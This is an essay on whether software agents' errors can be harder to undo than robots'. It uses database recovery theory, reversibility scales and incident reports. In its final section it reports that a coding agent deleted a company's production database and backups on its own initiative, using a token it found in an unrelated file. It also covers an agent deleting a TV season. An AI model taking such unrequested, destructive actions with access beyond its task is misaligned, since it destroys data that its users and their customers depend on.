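# Can a software agent's errors be harder to undo than a robot's?

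## The contrast between robot errors and software errors, and the argument against it

A software agent is an AI system that uses tools to run code, operate other programs, send messages and make payments. A robot is a software-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and moves or applies force in them. Writers on robotics often say that people can roll back a software error but not a collision. There is also a case for the reverse, since a message, payment, leak or deletion can be permanent too, and a software agent can affect many people in these ways before anyone stops it, whereas one robot can damage only what it can reach.

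Suppose an assistant with access to a mailbox picks the wrong Maria from the address book and sends her a colleague's salary review. Vanlightly observes in *Remediation*, a blog post about repairing the damage that AI agents do, that once the wrong person has read an email, it "can't be unread". Now suppose a household robot reaches for a plate and knocks over a glass. Somebody can wipe up the spill or, if the glass breaks, sweep it up and buy another. The robot's accident is more visible, but not obviously harder to undo.

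### How software agents and robots act

Most current software agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Text changes nothing by itself, so the agent acts on the outside world through tool calls, each of which is one action through one tool. Developers give the model a list of tools and the inputs each one needs (a tool for sending email needs a recipient, a subject and a body). The model outputs the name of a tool and values for its inputs. An ordinary program reads this output, runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next call. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that in an agent that works through many such steps, people decide which functions exist and the system determines which of them to run, when and how.

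Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can notice and discard it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. If the same model has tools, the same misunderstanding can delete a record or trigger a payment, which later text will not undo.

A robot's action goes through more stages than a software agent's. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares agents operating computers with agents operating robots, describes two. The system first selects an action at the level of the task, such as a skill, a waypoint or a trajectory. A controller then turns that selection into joint positions, speeds or torques over time. A movement can therefore go wrong partway through, and a person or a safety mechanism can sometimes stop it before it finishes.

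The two categories overlap. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers now build language models into robots, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes designs in which the model calls a grasping skill much as it would call any other tool. One system could both knock over the glass and misdirect the email. Sorting the errors is therefore cleaner than sorting the machines. A robot that emails a photograph of somebody's bedroom to the wrong address has made a software agent's error. Software that opens valves in a factory also blurs the distinction, because its errors can have direct physical effects.

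### The usual contrast

Grid Robotics also states the contrast most fully. It attributes the success of coding agents to the unusually convenient environment they work in. A coding agent typically runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that engineers can copy, reset and replay. Version control keeps a history of every change to its files. If the agent breaks something, engineers can restore a snapshot, a complete copy of the system at one moment, and let the agent try again. This works because a program's state is data, which engineers can copy exactly and easily, as they cannot do with a physical space such as a kitchen.

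Grid Robotics compares coding agents with physical agents in a table. It lists version control, snapshots and retries for the coding agent, and collisions and damage for the physical agent, adding that "physical state cannot be rolled back". It concludes that robot designers must enforce safety before an action starts, in a layer beneath the model, because they cannot count on repairing the result.

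*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that carry memory, permissions and unfinished tasks between sessions, makes the same point with the examples of a web purchase, which a shop can sometimes refund, and a glass knocked over by a robot, where people can only mitigate the result. *HarnessPAI* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026), which describes a system that writes and revises programs for robots, gives a similar example in which an arm in a simulated kitchen may knock over a pot and end the attempt for good. "Irreversible" has a rather narrow sense there, because the robot's program had no way to go on, though a person in a real kitchen could pick the pot up.

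Writers on AI safety share this view. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for safe physical AI, call direct interaction with the environment the most dangerous property of such systems because its consequences are so often irreversible. They add that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) stress in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* that failures of physical agents in medicine, transport and industry will endanger lives.

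Only the worry about irreversible consequences is strictly about undoing. A machine can be hard to switch off while the damage it does is easy to repair, and a severe injury can heal. But a death is both severe and permanent, and deaths are the best evidence for the usual contrast between robot errors and software errors.

### What its authors concede

Most of these papers qualify the contrast more than its short form suggests. Grid Robotics says that its table compares robots with sandboxed coding agents, the setting in which digital agents are most mature. It grants that agents working on the web or on a desktop also meet environments that change, hide part of their state, or offer no rollback, and calls these "milder forms" of the physical difficulty. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that detects its own errors on a screen and returns to a usable state, but warn that the example does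 not make digital actions "universally reversible", because external services, permissions and irreversible transactions can also remove options. The Darwin Agent Team allows that some robot errors need only a few extra recovery actions.

When a software agent makes errors in a sandbox, they have not yet reached anybody. The equivalent for robots is a simulator, which engineers reset all the time. A like-for-like comparison would be between a robot in someone's home and a software agent with access to a live mailbox and a company's payment account. In that comparison, the claim that the software agent's errors are milder needs evidence.

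The contrast also depends a good deal on the choice of examples. Ding and colleagues compare a refundable purchase with a toppled glass, although a few paragraphs earlier they list a sent message, a deleted record and a committed purchase among the real side effects of web agents. In an accident from *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot arm in an unusual posture drove its elbow into a camera, and the AI system controlling the arm then recalibrated the camera itself. Comparing that accident with the misdirected email gives the opposite result, since the software error is the lasting one. Neither pair is a representative sample of robot and software errors.

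### The opposing argument

No single author appears to have made the whole opposing argument. The version below combines points from work on agent design, database-style recovery and robotics, often made as asides in papers about something else.

1. Some effects of a software agent's actions are beyond anyone's power to restore.
2. Those effects are as permanent as physical damage.
3. One robot's reach, meaning the people, things and systems that it can affect before somebody stops it, limits the harm that it can do.
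4. No such limit holds for one software agent.

Therefore the worst errors of one software agent can leave more that nobody can undo than the worst errors of one robot.

In support of the first premise, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian list deleting a record, submitting a form, sending a message and committing a financial transaction as actions whose consequences may persist regardless of what the agent does next. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a method for keeping several agents from spoiling one another's work, explains that the command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to undo it. The deletion can therefore be reversed only if something has saved a copy beforehand. Preparation does not help with external mail and payments, which "admit no reverse at any cost".

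That statement seems to contradict the refundable purchase in *Always-On Agents*, but the two are compatible because a refund is a second payment that compensates for the first without erasing it. A reader who does count a full refund as an undo will find fewer permanent digital effects, and the first premise will look weaker to them.

The second premise is only about how long the harm lasts. It requires that a leaked medical record stay leaked, not that the leak be as bad as a broken leg. One objection is that secrets go stale and recipients forget, while a severed finger does not grow back. In the premise's favor, most bones heal and most broken glasses are cheap to replace. Grid Robotics calls the digital difficulty milder, which in effect denies the premise, or at least denies that it holds for most of what web agents do.

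The third premise draws on ordinary robot accidents. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* describes a mobile robot that turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet. The harm went no further because the base stopped there. Two things could defeat the premise. First, some physical effects, such as fire, keep spreading after the robot has stopped moving, and Alt and colleagues mention an automated laboratory that releases a hazardous compound. Second, the premise covers only one robot, while Alt and colleagues are concerned with irreversible harm at scale from widely deployed machines. A fault shared by ten thousand robots can cause harm wherever any of them operates.

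On the fourth premise, Morabito and Tatipamula observe that digital agents operate at machine speed and that customer-service agents deal with millions of users every day. A tool call addressed to a mailing list takes no more effort than one addressed to a single person. But the figure of millions describes customer-service agents as a class. If the third premise is about a single robot rather than a fleet, the fourth has to be about a single agent without its copies, and it is not always clear what a single agent is when one instruction can start hundreds of copies on the same account. The premise also depends on what the agent's owner allows it to access, since an agent that can only write drafts for a person to send has very little reach.

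The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises unless the same effects are both widespread and permanent. An agent might corrupt a million records, all of which the company restores from a backup, and also send one email to the wrong person that can't be recalled. The only permanent effect would then be that one email. Sending a private file to a hundred thousand strangers, however, would have an effect that is both widespread and permanent.

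### Three claims and the evidence each would need

"Harder to undo" can mean several things, and the argument supports some of them better than others. The weakest claim is the **existence claim**, that some errors of software agents are impossible to undo. It follows from the first premise alone. One well-documented case would establish it, provided the record shows that the people affected really had no backup, recall or reversal available, and did not just believe so at the time. Grid Robotics and Chen and colleagues both come close to conceding it, so it contradicts only the least qualified version of the usual contrast.

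The **worst-case claim**, the conclusion of the numbered argument, is that the worst errors of one software agent leave more that nobody can undo than the worst errors of one robot. Incident reports can help test this claim if they record how many people or systems an error affected, how long it ran, and how much was restored. They cannot settle it alone, since the worst incident so far need not be the worst possible one. The claim also needs an account of what stops each kind of error from spreading further. Speed, strength and fences limit a robot's errors, while permissions, spending limits and human approval limit an agent's. Finally, there is no agreed way to weigh one death against a million disclosed addresses, so a person could accept every figure in the record and still reject the claim.

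The **typical-case claim** is that a software agent's ordinary errors are harder to undo than a robot's. None of the four premises supports it, because they concern what can happen and how far it can go, while the typical case depends on how often it happens. Supporting the claim would require a fair sample of everyday errors by both software agents and robots, with a record of whether people restored what mattered after each one.

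Waghmare and Sufi (2026) observe in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it, and they rate 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. These ratings do not show how often agents make irreversible errors. A tool with irreversible effects might account for one call in ten thousand or for half of them, and agents might err with it more or less often than with other tools. The comparable data for robots would be a log of bumps, drops and spills, with what it took to put each one right. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* reports a few such incidents, involving the cabinet, the camera, and a wrist that overloaded and stopped the robot as it lifted a bucket from a squat, but these are far too few to give a rate.

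## What makes an error irreversible

Counting the errors that people corrected requires a test for whether an error has been corrected. Database engineers needed such a test long before software agents existed. A bank's computer can crash halfway through a transfer, after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other. Engineers therefore group the steps into a transaction. The system commits the transaction, making its results final, only if every step succeeds. Otherwise, it aborts the transaction and undoes any changes the earlier steps made.

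### Actions that a computer cannot take back

Removing the earlier steps works only if the system can undo them. Jim Gray, in *The Transaction Concept* (1981), sorted actions into three kinds on this basis. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, does not need to be undone because nothing depends on it. The system can undo a protected action, such as changing a database record, and must do so if the transaction aborts. The system cannot undo a real action once it has happened. Gray's examples of real actions are committing a transaction and operating real devices, such as cash dispensers and airplane wings.

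A system can undo a protected action because it keeps an undo log. For each change, it writes a record containing the name of the transaction, the object, and the object's old and new values. It saves this record to storage that survives a crash before it saves the change itself, a rule that Lindsay credits to Gray in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008). To abort a transaction, the system goes through the transaction's records and restores each old value. If the transaction had lowered an account balance from $500 to $400, the system would set it back to $500.

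Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth. By following the string back, Theseus could reverse his entry but not his killing of the Minotaur. Gray also mentions Hansel and Gretel, whose trail of crumbs would have served as a log if a bird had not eaten it. Because a log can be lost, he recommends keeping copies on several devices that fail independently.

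Gray's account of how transactions interfere with one another suggests why committing a transaction counts as a real action, even though the system only writes one more record to the log. Until a transaction commits, the system hides its changes from all the others. Otherwise a second transaction could read a change, act on it and commit, and the system could no longer undo the first without also undoing the second. Once the first has committed, anyone may read its results and rely on them. If a payroll program commits a wrong salary and a pension program then calculates a contribution from it, restoring the old salary from the log leaves the contribution wrong.

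After a transaction commits, Gray allows only further transactions, which he calls compensating transactions, to alter its effects. His example is an extra payment to somebody who received too little. Accountants have long corrected errors this way, by adding a new entry and never altering an old one.

Gray's remedy for real actions on the outside world is to delay them until the transaction has committed. The system logs each action and numbers it so that a restart after a crash does not perform it twice. The delay stops a cash machine from paying out on a transfer that later aborts. But if the customer or the program asked for the wrong amount, the transaction still commits and the machine pays out that amount.

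Gray drew the boundary more plainly in The Register's interview *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006). He said that nobody can un-drill a hole in a piece of metal, and that the only way to abort a missile after firing it is to destroy it, but a magnetic pole on a disk can go from north to south and back. Gray's boundary separates what stays inside the system from what has left it, rather than digital things from physical ones, since a disk is as physical as a piece of metal. Lindsay's list of real actions likewise covers messages to the outside as well as sensors and actuators. On this account, drilling the hole and emailing the wrong Maria are the same kind of action.

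Gray's definition of a "real" action concerns what the computer system can undo. People can often undo more, so a real action is not necessarily irreversible. Lindsay adds that real actions can be compensated for, and jokingly suggests, for a fired missile, "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". That would correct the stock records but leave the target destroyed.

### The output-commit problem

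The same difficulty is worse in systems made of several programs. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes programs that save checkpoints, which are copies of their own state, and restart from the latest one after a crash. Suppose a program sends a message after its last checkpoint and then crashes. It restarts in a state from before it sent the message, but another program has already received it. The receiver must then roll back too, and so must any program it has since sent messages to. In the worst case, every program returns to its initial state, which engineers call the domino effect.

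Rolling a system back to an earlier state does not undo the output it has already sent. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. They therefore treat everything outside the system as one special process that never rolls back. Before sending any output, the system must make sure it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails afterwards. This is called the output-commit problem, a name that goes back to Strom and Yemini in 1985. The usual solutions save the state, or a log of the events that led to it, before releasing the output. This delays the output, and engineers compare solutions partly by the length of the delay.

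If a software agent is restored to a checkpoint from before it sent an email, it might have no record of the email and send it again. Keeping the agent's memory consistent with what it has already done prevents this repetition, but doesn't prevent it from sending the wrong email in the first place. A company could restore its agent to any earlier state and still be unable to retrieve a salary review that the agent had emailed by mistake.

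### Three conditions for exact restoration

Two outcomes need separate names here. Exact restoration returns everything that matters to its state before the error. Compensation is a new action that makes up for the error without erasing it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
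- The actor can write that state back without help from another person.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may show exactly what a database contained yesterday, but a person who can read the log may not have permission to change the database. The misdirected salary review fails the last condition because Maria has read it, even though the assistant can delete the message from its own mailbox and make the mailbox look as it did before.

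Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to build a scale of five classes. A class describes what happens when a tool call succeeds as requested, so sending an email to the wrong address counts as a success, and the scale doesn't cover a broken mail program. If a call has several effects, the one hardest to recover from determines the class.

| Class | Name | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent |
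| R1 | Restorable | A record of the earlier state that the actor can write back, with no outside observers of the change |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords, availability or physical state also belong here |
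| R4 | Irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible, as after a disclosure or the destruction of the only copy |

Waghmare and Sufi's scale puts changes in physical state at R3 by default and disclosure at R4. This ordering favors the opposing argument but isn't evidence for it. They wrote the scale for software tools, few of which move physical objects, and a fatal physical accident would clearly meet the description of R4.

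Other researchers classify actions differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes: actions that leave the world unchanged, reversible actions, compensable actions and irreversible actions. They count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Much of this disagreement depends on what the email contained. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't make Maria forget a colleague's salary. Neither error can be undone exactly, and only the first can be compensated for, so a single label covering both restoration and compensation will mislead somebody.

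### When restoring the old state destroys new work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some ordinary ways of undoing an action work. In one set of tests, a program edited a small text file, and in some cases another writer changed the file afterwards. The researchers then tried three methods of removing the first edit, repeating each case on four versions of the file with different characters and line endings.

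Restoring a snapshot of the whole file worked every time if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. If somebody had, restoring the snapshot erased the later work in all four versions, even when that work was in a different paragraph. A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the file as it was for a person to sort out. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve edits to the same line.

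Similar problems arose with Git, the version-control program most software developers use. Git stores a project's history as a chain of saved changes called commits, and the documented way to undo a commit is to step back one from the latest. When another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, stepping back removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. In a different test, the agent's commit completed an unfinished merge of two branches. Stepping back restored the files and the branch but lost the markers that record a merge in progress.

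In the clearest case, the agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and somebody else inserted a row. The researchers then undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which also deleted the row. The database now matched its original state exactly, so a check comparing the two would have reported a perfect restoration. In another SQLite test, the tool had already committed the agent's update by the time it returned a result, so the rollback command found no open transaction to act on. The researchers could still reverse the update using saved copies of the old values, and they designed the reversal to do nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

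Gray wrote in 1981 that if one transaction changes a value, a second changes it again and the first then aborts, the second change should survive. For quantities that change only by addition and subtraction, a system can achieve this by recording the amount of each change instead of the old value. Suppose an agent wrongly takes $100 from an account holding $500, and the customer then deposits $50. Restoring the old value gives $500 and loses the deposit, whereas adding $100 to the current balance gives the correct $550. Gray acknowledged that nobody knew how far this method would extend beyond addition and subtraction.

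These tests are small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to check particular claims about recovery, not to form a representative sample. They used invented files and databases, and applied edits one after another rather than simultaneously. The results show that a successful rollback can cause new damage, but don't measure how often this happens in practice. They do weaken the simplest form of the usual contrast between software and robots, in which engineers restore a snapshot and the software error is gone. That description fits a sandbox, where the agent normally works alone.

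### Which state, whose means and what deadline

Whether an error is reversible depends on which parts of the world count. In the Git tests, Waghmare and Sufi compared the branch, the files and the pending-merge markers, but ignored internal timestamps. Had they included those, even the ordinary undo would probably have failed the test. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. A definition that includes the passage of time makes every error irreversible, so it cannot separate errors that can be undone from those that can't.

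Exact restoration therefore has to mean restoring what people care about having back, and people can disagree about what that is. It also doesn't cover losses that occur before the restoration. If a shop's website goes down for two hours and engineers then restore it completely, the shop has still lost two hours of sales.

Whether an error is reversible also depends on who has to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi ask what the actor can restore with its existing authority. That test suits someone deciding whether to let an agent act alone, but it is a poor basis for comparing software agents with robots. It would put a deleted file in R3 if only an administrator could retrieve it, yet a spilled drink is not hard to undo just because the robot cannot use a mop. A fair comparison has to include the people around both machines. An error is then irreversible if the people concerned cannot exactly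 restore what was changed with the means they have.

The means of undoing an action can vary in ways that its name does not reveal. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsent draft and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a richer editor came back empty in all three browsers. The researchers note that they tried only the methods open to an ordinary user, so an empty box does not prove that the text is unrecoverable. A forensic laboratory might recover it, but most people don't have access to one.

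Finally, whether an error is reversible depends on how much time there is to undo it. Sunstein considers calling an effect irreversible when restoration is impossible or extremely difficult "on a relevant timescale", and notes that people can restore even a lost forest if they have long enough. For a payroll database, that timescale may be a single day, so a backup that takes a week to load would restore every record too late for payday. Many systems also keep deleted files and old versions only for a limited period, so an error can become irreversible if nobody notices it in time.

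### Permanence, cost and substitutes

Whether an error can be undone is a separate question from how bad it is. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but does not call for special precautions. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action that can be compensated for can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

Sunstein distinguishes two reasons for caring about irreversibility. The first comes from economics, where an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, meaning money that the investor cannot recover. Advertising is a clear example, and office equipment is a partial one, because its resale price is well below what the buyer paid. Someone who expects to know more later has a reason to pay to keep the choice open, and economists call the value of doing so option value. Holding an agent's email as a draft until a person has read it also keeps a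 choice open, but it delays the email. Sunstein warns that either choice in a decision may cause irreversible losses. For example, the deadline for a job application can pass while the draft is waiting for approval.

The other reason comes from environmental ethics. Sunstein argues that people who mourn an extinct species mean that the loss is incommensurable with money, not merely that replacing the species would be expensive. No sum is the same kind of thing as what was lost, so even a generous payment leaves the loss in place. This doesn't make the species infinitely valuable, since people spend only finite amounts on protecting wildlife, friendships and even their children.

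The two conceptions count different errors as irreversible. A factory that stops for a day loses output that it cannot recover, but money may cover the whole loss. No payment can make up for losing the only copy of a family photograph, although most strangers would think it worthless. Robots and software agents can both cause either kind of loss, as a robot can burn the print and an agent can delete the file. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. An auditor can verify a refund, but has no comparable way to check whether an apology has repaired a working relationship.

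### What "more irreversible" can mean

The existence claim, that some errors of software agents are impossible to undo, needs only a yes-or-no definition of irreversibility. The other two claims compare errors, so they need degrees of irreversibility. Sunstein suspects that irreversibility is a continuum and that the useful question is what reversal would cost. Database research also offers a range of remedies. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* covers everything from the traditional undo to special-purpose actions that depend on the application.

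One error can be more irreversible than another in at least four ways: people can restore a smaller share of what it damaged, restoration costs more, restoration takes longer, or the permanent loss affects more people. Two errors can rank in opposite orders on different measures. Suppose one agent deletes ten files, of which engineers recover five, and another corrupts a million records, of which they recover all but a hundred. The first error is far worse by share lost, at 50 percent against 0.01 percent, but the second destroys twenty times as many items.

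The number of people affected is perhaps different from the other measures, because it describes how much irreversible damage there is, not how hard any of it is to reverse. The worst-case claim still relies on it, because the argument for that claim is about how many people an error can reach. The typical-case claim is about difficulty, so it needs evidence on share, cost or delay. A leak to a hundred thousand people is good evidence for the worst-case claim but is little help in judging the typical-case one.

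A single scale would avoid the conflicts between measures. Zhai and colleagues propose one for when a user changes an agent's instructions partway through a task. It adds whatever is needed to compensate for the agent's actions to the finished work that the agent must throw away. If an agent has booked the wrong flight, the total might be a $40 cancellation fee plus six planning steps to repeat. Adding these up requires somebody to decide how many dollars a step is worth, which is easy enough in this case. Under Sunstein's second conception, we should distrust attempts to decide how many dollars, or how many leaked addresses, a crushed hand is worth, even though courts and insurers cannot avoid making this kind of conversion.

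### Five test cases

Suppose a robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf and the owner returns it to the table. Moving the cup is a real action in Gray's terms, because it is an operation on a real device, and it starts out in R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, because it changes physical state. Yet the owner restores everything that matters in a few seconds. Carrying the cup back requires no log and is a new action, as a compensating transaction is, but it counts as exact restoration because of its result. Physical state cannot be rolled back, but in many cases a new action can restore it.

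If a cup breaks and the owner buys an identical one, the kitchen is as it was, but someone has paid a few dollars to compensate for the loss. If a grandmother made the cup, no shop sells a substitute, and money cannot repair the loss. Digital files have an advantage if they are backed up, because a copy is as good as the original to practically everyone.

Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier and the supplier sends the money back. The balance is what it was before, but the accounts now show two payments. This too is compensation, even when the refund is complete. Whether the payer could have forced the refund depends on the rules of the payment system. If a full refund counts as an undo, so does paying to replace the cup, because that payment also puts the owner back in the earlier position. In either case, the refund doesn't cover losses caused by the wait, such as a late fee if the payer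 missed the rent.

Once Maria has read the message, nobody can make her unlearn her colleague's salary. This irreversible error may be trivial, since she may forget the figure or never have cared about it. It becomes serious if she tells the whole office, which spreads the information without any further action by the agent. Compensation depends on what the message revealed, and the colleague whose salary it was has the strongest claim to it, despite having taken no part in the exchange.

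A death is irreversible whichever state, actor and deadline we choose, because no one can restore the person at any time or at any price. Money paid to the family may replace lost income, and Sunstein's point about incommensurable losses applies to the rest. The death and the salary email both belong in R4, so comparing robots with software agents by counting R4 events would give a fatal crushing the same weight as the email.

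## Deleted data and production systems

Of the lasting errors considered here, people have the best chance of undoing a deletion, because a backup can replace a deleted file exactly, though it can't reverse a leak. If software errors are usually easier to undo than robot errors anywhere outside a sandbox, that should be true of deleted data. Whether it is depends on what survives the deletion and whether the people affected can get to it in time.

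### How deletion works

On most computers, an ordinary deletion removes a file's entry from the index of where files are stored on the disk and marks its space as free. The contents stay there until the computer writes over them, so a specialist can sometimes recover them. However, many solid-state drives automatically clear freed space soon afterwards, and a customer who rents storage from a cloud company cannot examine the disk at all.

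Overwriting a file can be worse than deleting it, because the file keeps its name and the old contents never go to a recycle bin. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44 percent, deletions 39 percent and leaks of secrets 17 percent. Some agents replaced source code with placeholder text or emptied files.

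Many services protect their customers with soft deletion, which hides data but keeps them for a fixed period. Railway, a company that rents servers and databases to software developers, does this with volumes, the virtual disks on which its customers store data. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, the system gives the volume a deletion date 48 hours ahead, emails the administrators and waits. If somebody cancels, the system clears the date and restores the volume. Otherwise, the machine that holds the volume runs a command that destroys it and everything stored beneath it. But in the code that Abdelwahab prints, the system deletes the volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay, or does not identify the user and the change it belongs to.

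Larger services often keep a replica as well, which is a second live copy of a database that repeats every change to the first. The replica can take over if a disk breaks, but if somebody deletes a table by mistake, the replica normally deletes it too, often within seconds. Protecting data from a mistaken command requires a copy that does not follow the original, such as last night's backup. But if one password controls both the database and its backups, anyone using that password can delete both, even if the backups are in another country.

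An agent can also destroy data without running anything that looks like a deletion. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports 1,579 trials that ended in lost data. In 63 of them, about 4 percent, the agent had not successfully run any command that the scoring program recognized as destructive. In 62 of those 63, it had run a command that wrote to the lost item or affected the whole server.

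### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers measure how well a backup works by its recovery point and recovery time. The recovery point is the moment to which the backup restores the data, so anything written later is missing. The recovery time is how long the system takes to come back into use.

Suppose an online shop receives 30 orders an hour and backs up its database every midnight. At 8 p.m. an agent deletes the database. The newest backup is 20 hours old, so the restored database lacks 600 orders. If engineers need six hours to load the backup and check it, the shop reopens at 2 a.m., having missed about 180 more orders. Staff may be able to reconstruct many of the 600 from confirmation emails and payment records, but even a perfect backup could not contain the 180 that customers never placed.

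Hourly backups would cut the first loss to about 30 orders at most, but they wouldn't reduce the second. For that, the shop would need a faster way to restore its data, such as a spare server with a recent copy already loaded.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the deletion straight away. Suppose instead that the agent deletes a rarely used table on a Monday afternoon, and that the shop makes a backup every night and keeps the latest seven. If nobody notices by the following Monday morning, all seven backups date from after the deletion, and the shop has no copy of the table.

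### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, described on X how a coding agent had deleted the company's database (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test copy of the production system. The production system is the live system and data that customers depend on.

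According to Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It looked for a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete volumes. With it, the agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume that held the production database, and Railway's system did so without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

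The deletion also erased the backups that PocketOS had set up. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored the newest backup he could still use, which was three months old. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies piece together reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

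In a post published on Saturday, 25 April, Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", which would be Friday, 24 April. The post also mentions a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls the incident a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote that 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were already working again by then, though with large gaps in their records, so the complete loss of service was probably shorter than 30 hours. The loss of the data lasted longer, two days according to Computing.

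Railway restored the database on the Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Crane says he notified Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Getting help from somebody who could restore the data seems to have taken most of the two days.

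In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer was "back up with all their data" and that Railway keeps "disaster backups" offsite even for customers who set up no backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but does not specify which copy the engineers used. Railway has since given deletions through this route the same 48-hour delay as deletions from its dashboard.

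The two companies agree on the main events, but several details have only one source.

| Detail | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| The credential mismatch in the staging environment | Crane |
| A token from a local file and a single request that deleted the production volume | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| Nine seconds | Crane |
| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment | The agent's own explanation, as Crane quotes it |
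| Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions | Crane; Abdelwahab says that it did, but that the right choice was not obvious |
| The deletion destroyed the customer's backups | Crane; Abdelwahab says that it made them look unavailable |

The agent's explanation is the weakest of these sources. When Crane asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A language model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far, so the answer may match what led to the deletion request, but it is not a record of it. Railway confirms the request itself, so that fact doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

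### Losses that stayed lost

Another Railway customer had made the same mistake eleven days before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that two volumes had ended up attached at the same place and that the database would not start. The customer tried to remove one with the same command that the PocketOS agent later used, but chose the one holding the production data. The customer then asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup from before 20:40 UTC on 13 April. An employee replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion" and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions from the dashboard.

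No recovery is reported in the thread, but the employee mentions a duplicate thread, so the customer may have had better news elsewhere. There is also no mention of an AI agent. The case is still relevant because Railway wrote two weeks later, about PocketOS, that it kept disaster backups for every customer. If so, there may well have been a usable copy of this database too when the employee called the deletion permanent. But customers can hardly use a backup that they don't know about and that support staff don't offer. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib, and Crane ended up dealing with the chief executive.

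Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an article from October 2026, relays a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* about the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. The newspaper's sources said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage, which survived. A new edit might be as good as the old one or better, but it would only compensate for the loss, because nobody can recover the months of work or every choice the editors made the first time.

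TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both accounts could be true if TV4 means that somebody gave the agent access it should never have had. Until more is known, the case is good evidence that a deletion can be permanent, but weaker evidence that an agent caused this one.

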